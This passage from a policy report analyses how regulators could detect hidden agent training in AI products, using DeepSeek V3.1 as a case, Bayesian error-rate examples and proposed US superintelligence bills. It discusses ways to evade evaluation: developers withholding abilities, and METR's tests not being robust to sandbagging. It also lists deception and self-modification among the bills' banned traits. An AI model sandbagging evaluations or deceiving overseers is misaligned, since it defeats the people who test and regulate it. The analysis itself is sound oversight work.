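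### Would an analyst have flagged V3.1?

Suppose DeepSeek had called V3.1 a reasoning update and said nothing about agents. An analyst who trusted the company's scores would probably have flagged the model. In log-odds, its scores rose from V3-0324's by 0.85 on SWE-bench Verified and 1.09 on Terminal-Bench. If the analyst expected no improvement and the standard error were 0.49, the invented figure from the worked example earlier in the report, these rises would be 1.7 and 2.2 standard errors. That would justify asking DeepSeek for its training records, but not accusing it of lying.

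An analyst who had only NIST's scores would probably not have flagged V3.1. From R1-0528 to V3.1, NIST's SWE-bench Verified score rose by 10 points, about half the rise DeepSeek reported, and its CVE-Bench score hardly changed. The SWE-bench rise is 0.41 in log-odds, which is less than one standard error if we assume the same invented margin.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the scaffold. DeepSeek ran SWE-bench in its own internal framework, which its engineers could have adapted to V3.1 or used to train it. DeepSeek and NIST both report 44.6% for R1-0528, but DeepSeek's figure for V3.1 is 11 points higher than NIST's. V3.1 thus seems to benefit from DeepSeek's framework while R1-0528 does not, which is roughly the pattern expected if V3.1 is familiar with the framework's format. This comparison is only a crude version of the test for familiarity with a format, because the two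 organisations may also have used different limits and settings. When NIST tested DeepSeek's later V4 model, for example, it used a plain ReAct agent and a fixed token budget.

The Terminal-Bench result is less open to this objection, because DeepSeek used a named framework, Terminus 1, instead of its own.

The BrowseComp result should count for very little, because the rise reflects both a new model and a new scaffold. R1-0528 worked in a predefined search workflow, while V3.1 called a search tool over many turns, in a format that DeepSeek designed for this. An analyst who knew about the new format could still treat the format itself as a trace of agent training, since a developer has little reason to design a multi-turn search format for a model that only answers questions.

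V3.1 also had about 840 billion more tokens of pretraining than V3, an increase of nearly 6%. DeepSeek used 630 billion of them to extend the model's context to 32,000 tokens and 209 billion to extend it to 128,000. This extra training could have helped V3.1 remember the early part of a long run, even without agent data. In the mid-training experiment by Singhal and colleagues, longer passages and natural software data added little, which is some reason to doubt that context explains most of the gain. But DeepSeek describes the new data only as long documents, which could include agent logs.

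The published weights would allow a better test. DeepSeek released V3.1's base model as well as the finished product, so a tester could compare that base model with V3's under a protocol such as ASAP. If V3.1's base were already much better at agent work, at least part of the gain would come from the extra tokens. If the two bases did equally well, post-training would be the likelier cause.

### Later releases

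An analyst who didn't know about the extra agent training in DeepSeek's next update, V3.1-Terminus, could easily have taken its software gains for noise. DeepSeek says the update further optimised the model's work as a code agent and a search agent. SWE-bench Verified rose only from 66.0% to 68.4%, a gain of 12 tasks out of 500, and Terminal-Bench rose from 31.3% to 36.7%. BrowseComp rose by 8.5 points, but its Chinese version fell by 4.2, and DeepSeek had changed the search tools again. Most scores on non-agent tests stayed flat, as they should if only agent work improved.

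The trajectories of a later model are more revealing. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the model often checked its own work redundantly, which made its runs exceed the 128,000-token limit and lowered its final score. Du and colleagues saw more self-checking, among other changes, when they gave an already capable agent more reinforcement learning. A tester who looked only at V3.2's success rates would therefore have counted a sign of agent training as a weakness.

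V3.2's developers also report gains on benchmarks whose tools and environments were not used in its reinforcement learning. If that is typical, a tester doesn't have to guess which environments a developer used.

### How far one developer's history goes

DeepSeek's models support the idea that agent ability can lag well behind reasoning ability and then rise quickly with training. METR's February report included two different guesses about this, first that fine-tuning V3 for agent work would not significantly change the results, and second that basic agent post-training might significantly increase its abilities. V3.1, which DeepSeek built from the same base, supports the second guess.

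The history can't be used to estimate how often the method would wrongly flag an honest developer. Only V3 and the original R1 are reasonably clean negative cases, and the method classified both correctly. Two correct results would be compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%, at the 95% confidence level, even if the cases were independent, and they aren't, because the two models share a base model.

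DeepSeek's experience with reasoning training may not apply to other companies. The larger gain from GPT-4o to o1-preview may mean OpenAI included some agent training, or that its reasoning training carried over better to agent work. In the second case, an analyst who used DeepSeek as the reference would wrongly suspect OpenAI of hidden agent training.

V3.1 was also an easy case because DeepSeek wanted people to notice its agent ability. It published the agent scores, documented the tool formats and included sample trajectories with the weights. A company hiding agent training would do none of this and might make the product underperform. METR warns that its tests of DeepSeek's models were not robust to sandbagging. For the June estimates, it spent only about one working day eliciting each model's abilities.

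Hindsight makes the trial even easier, because anyone comparing V3.1 with its predecessors now knows which scores to look at. A fairer trial would follow the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, using models with and without agent training, built on several bases.

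## From evidence to a verdict

A regulator that tests many products needs to know how often the method flags honest companies, because a test can classify most products correctly and still be wrong about most of the ones it flags. All the numbers in the example below are assumptions, since nobody has measured how often such a test errs or how many developers would cheat.

### What one result is worth

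Suppose 20 developers sell products they describe as non-agentic, and 2 of them secretly train agents. A test flags 80% of violators that release their agent's full ability. It also flags 15% of honest developers, perhaps because their data was better than the tester expected.

If both violators release everything, the test will on average flag 1.6 violators (80% of 2) and 2.7 honest developers (15% of 18), so only 37% of its flags (1.6 of 4.3) will be correct. The test is right about 85% of honest developers, but they outnumber violators nine to one, so it still flags more honest developers than violators.

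Now assume that 70% of violators hold the ability back from the released product and that the test never flags them. The table gives averages over many such groups of 20 developers.

| | No violator withholds | 70% of violators withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Violators flagged | 1.6 | 0.48 |
| Honest developers flagged | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Chance of a violation after a flag | 37% | 15% |
| Violators with a clean result | 0.4 | 1.52 |
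| Honest developers with a clean result | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Chance of a violation after a clean result | 2.5% | 9% |

With withholding, a clean result lowers the probability of a violation only from 10% to 9%. Violators get clean results 76% of the time and honest developers 85% of the time, so a clean result hardly distinguishes them. A flag is a little more informative, because violators are flagged 24% of the time and honest developers 15% of the time.

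A better test would make flags much more convincing, but clean results only slightly more so. The best possible test of released products would catch every violator that released its agent's ability and never flag an honest developer. Every flag would then be correct, but the probability of a violation after a clean result would still be 7.2%, because 1.4 of the 19.4 developers with clean results would be violators that had withheld the ability.

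The assumption that the test never flags a withheld agent is somewhat extreme. A violator that sells a copy saved before agent training is in effect selling an honest product, which the test might flag 15% of the time, like any other honest product. Then 20% of flags would fall on violators, some by chance, and a clean result would leave a 7.9% probability of a violation. If more than 81% of violators instead suppress the ability so thoroughly that the test never flags them, a flag becomes evidence of honesty.

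### Combining several tests

A tester will usually have several results for a product, such as capability gaps on two agent benchmarks. Multiplying their likelihood ratios is justified only if the results are independent, both among violators and among honest developers. In the example without withholding, a flag is 5.3 times as probable from a violator as from an honest developer. Two independent flags would give a ratio of 28 and raise the probability of a violation from 10% to 76%.

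This is valid only if the tests err independently. Two agent benchmarks probably don't, especially if the tester predicts both scores from the same reference models. When those models are out of date, an honest developer with better data will beat both predictions for the same reason. The correct calculation for results A and B is

ratio(A and B) = [P(A | violator) ÷ P(A | honest)] × [P(B | A, violator) ÷ P(B | A, honest)].

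The second factor depends on how probable B is once A is known. Assume that, among the developers flagged by the first test, the second test flags 90% of the violators and 60% of the honest ones. The second factor is then only 1.5, and the combined ratio is 8. The probability of a violation is 47%, not 76%. In the group of 20, both tests flag an average of 1.44 violators and 1.62 honest developers, so an investigator who multiplied the tests' separate ratios would be confident of violations in a group where slightly more than half the developers are honest.

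The 60% would be very hard to estimate. With 20 honest reference models, the first test would flag about three, and the estimate would depend on how those three did on the second test. Combining closely related tests into one score with one margin of error is safer. A result deserves separate weight when its likely errors have a different cause. For example, outdated reference models can inflate two capability gaps at once, but they can't put an agent company's private tool names into a product's output.

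Clean results are also correlated, because a violator that holds an ability back will probably pass every test of it. Assume that the test flags such violators as often as it flags honest products, 15% of the time, and that repeated tests are otherwise independent. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for ten clean results would lower the probability of a violation to 0.8%. The correct figure is 7.2%, and most of the drop comes from the first test.

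### Where the starting probability comes from

The example assumes a violation rate of 10%, but a real regulator would not know the rate. Gwern's argument about the advantages of agents provides a motive for cheating but no estimate of how often it happens. Employee reports would help in particular cases, but they would reveal little about companies whose staff keep quiet.

The best source for the rate of violators would be inspections of developers chosen at random, whatever their test results. The first estimates would still be rough. If inspectors examined 20 developers and found 2 violators, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to 32%. Without withholding, the probability that a flagged developer had committed a violation would then be anywhere from 6% to 71%. The inspectors might also miss some violators, so the true rate could be higher still.

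A regulator can adjust the rate for an individual company, for instance if it has misdescribed its training before. But the adjustment must not use the same evidence the test will measure. If officials already suspect a company because its product seems too good at long tasks, and then count its capability gap as new evidence, they count the same ability twice.

The starting probability also changes once developers know about the test. Some may stop training agents for fear of being caught, while those that continue have more reason to withhold the results. Suppose one of the two violators stops because of the announcement, and the chance that the other withholds its results rises to 90%. The test now flags 0.08 violators and 2.85 honest developers on average. Less than 3% of flagged developers are violators, compared with 5% of all developers.

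The test has halved the number of violations in this case, yet its flags have become worthless. A regulator that judged the programme by the number of flags it could confirm would conclude that the programme had failed. Honest developers may adapt too, by avoiding function calls or code repair that could raise their scores, which would make their products worse for customers.

Keeping the tasks, reference models and test dates private should slow this adaptation by making it harder for a developer to tune a product to just below the threshold. This secrecy does not help when a developer sells a copy of its model saved before agent training. Error rates measured on cooperative companies would not apply to developers trying to evade the test.

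### Matching the response to the evidence

A probability of 15% is far too low for punishment but may be high enough for a letter. Let p be the probability of a violation, F the harm of taking a step against an honest developer, and B the benefit of taking it against a violator, meaning the part of the cost of a missed violation that it avoids. The step is worth taking when p · B is greater than (1 − p) · F, or

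p > F ÷ (F + B).

The harms and benefits below are assumptions in arbitrary units.

| Response | Harm if the developer is honest | Benefit if it is a violator | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question to the developer | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| A request for training records | 5 | 40 | 11% |
| An inspection | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| A formal finding | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Without withholding, the test is quite useful. A flag raises the probability to 37%, enough to justify an inspection, and a clean result lowers it to 2.5%, too low to justify even a question. With 70% withholding, the probability is 15% after a flag and 9% after a clean result. The regulator should then question all 20 developers and inspect none on this evidence, and the test affects only whose training records the regulator requests.

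Asking developers about their training takes so little effort that it should probably be routine. The questions also need to be specific, because a developer can answer "Did you train an agent?" in a way that is technically true but evasive. It is better to ask whether the training data contained trajectories, which companies supplied synthetic data, and whether the developer distilled from an internal agent, because the answers can later be checked.

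Training records add more than another benchmark because they bear directly on what the developer did. Assume that a review finds signs of agent training at 60% of the flagged violators and, through misunderstandings, at 2% of the flagged honest developers. Finding such signs raises the probability that a flagged developer is a violator from 15% to 84%, which would justify an inspection but not yet a formal finding. Finding none lowers it to 7%. The assumed rate for violators is well below 100% partly because some would falsify their records.

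A formal finding should depend on evidence inspectors find inside the company, such as agent trajectories, training environment logs, or engineers' testimony. A large capability gap can support that evidence but can't replace it, because the gap doesn't show whether the developer knew about any agent data. Even if the rule makes intent irrelevant, inspectors still have to find the data.

The values of F and B depend heavily on the purpose of the rule. A false accusation can drive away a company's customers and expose its trade secrets, and the company will find it hard to prove its innocence. But Bengio and colleagues think agents could cause a catastrophe. If catching a violator by inspection were worth 1,000 units instead of 80, the threshold for inspections would fall to 4%, and the regulator should inspect all 20 developers, including those with clean results.

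High stakes are therefore a good reason to inspect widely, but not to punish companies on weak evidence. An inspection is not an accusation if every developer gets one. If 70% of violators were withholding and a regulator made a formal finding after every flag, it would condemn more than five honest developers for each violator it condemned, and most violators would still escape.

### Forbidding abilities instead of training

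Much of the difficulty comes from having to establish how a product was trained. If the law instead forbade an ability, a tester who saw a product use it would have found a violation, whether the ability came from secret reinforcement learning, a web crawl or good generalisation.

This would mostly remove the innocent explanations that cause false flags. Suppose the same 2 of 20 developers break an ability rule, and the test flags only 1% of the others because of measurement errors. If 70% of violators withhold, 73% of flags would be right, compared with 15% in the original example. But a developer with a clean result would still have a 7.9% chance of being in violation.

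An ability rule is also harder on honest developers because they can't be sure before training which abilities a model will acquire, whereas they can decide not to train on trajectories. They would need to test each saved version during training, and stop or change the training if a forbidden ability appeared. A training rule gives engineers clearer instructions, although its boundary can be hard to draw, as the pull requests in NVIDIA's data show.

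The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence mainly by a system's abilities. It is not law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

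The bill also bans systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, points out that one is enough for a ban. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

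These five traits are distinct from agency. A product could repair software alone for an hour without showing any of them, regardless of how its developer had trained it. But in practice, automating research and breaking into computers both take many dependent steps, so tests for them would largely measure agent ability and have the same problems with scaffolds and elicitation.

Some of the traits are much easier to measure than others. Hacking is the easiest, because a program can check whether an attack worked. Any chat model can write a false sentence that fools someone, so a regulator would have to specify how well a system must deceive, and whom. Self-modification may depend on the scaffold. If the tester's forty-line program sat in a folder that the model could edit, the model might rewrite the loop that runs it, but it is unclear whether that would count as modifying its own functions.

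Accelerating research is the trait that most clearly requires inference as well as measurement. Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were recently improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Such an estimate depends on how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. Reason also notes that it is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. The word "automate" avoids that question, but the bill's sponsors have said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own description the ban would cover leading models now in use.

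It is also unclear whether a system must show an ability as sold, or whether showing it after some work is enough. The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts as superintelligence a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the relevant capabilities. This is close to the distinction Greenblatt and colleagues draw between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. Adding a forty-line loop is surely an easy modification, but fine-tuning on 100 trajectories is a less clear case. A regulator could settle this by allowing the same fixed budget of money, data and working time for modifying every product it tests.

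The ban would apply to developing, possessing and funding such systems, and to deploying them inside or outside the company. So a developer could not comply by keeping its hacking model internal and selling a restricted version. Enforcing this would require access to the company's systems.

The penalties affect how much evidence a formal finding needs. Cappelletti reports sentences of up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and according to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. To show recklessness, a prosecutor would presumably have to prove what the developer knew about the risk, and internal test results would be far better evidence of that than an outsider's score.

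Besides these ability rules, the bill has a rule based on training, which would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. A regulator can check compute from records of chips and running time, but a compute limit is a poor substitute for a rule about agents. DeepSeek-V3.1, which its developer openly trained as an agent, would fall below the limit unless its post-training was extraordinarily large. Its pretraining, including the extra tokens added after V3, took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula.

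The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, combines the two approaches differently. According to Congress Docket, it covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but defines superintelligence by abilities, including long-term autonomous operation. The text on congress.wiki calls for independent third-party assessments and "blind model evaluations" where feasible. Blind testing would be especially valuable for judging hidden training, because an evaluator who knows the developer's account, as METR did with DeepSeek-V3, can easily interpret the trajectories to fit it.

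The Sanders and Casar bill would also require the new department to help seek international agreements to ban superintelligence. A government can order its own companies to hand over training records, but a foreign company may refuse, and product tests may then be the only evidence available. A RAND strategy paper, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, recommends that the United States build technology for verifying potential agreements. Until such technology exists, an agreement banning agent training would be much harder to enforce from abroad than one banning the sale of products with specified abilities, because other countries could at least buy and test the products.
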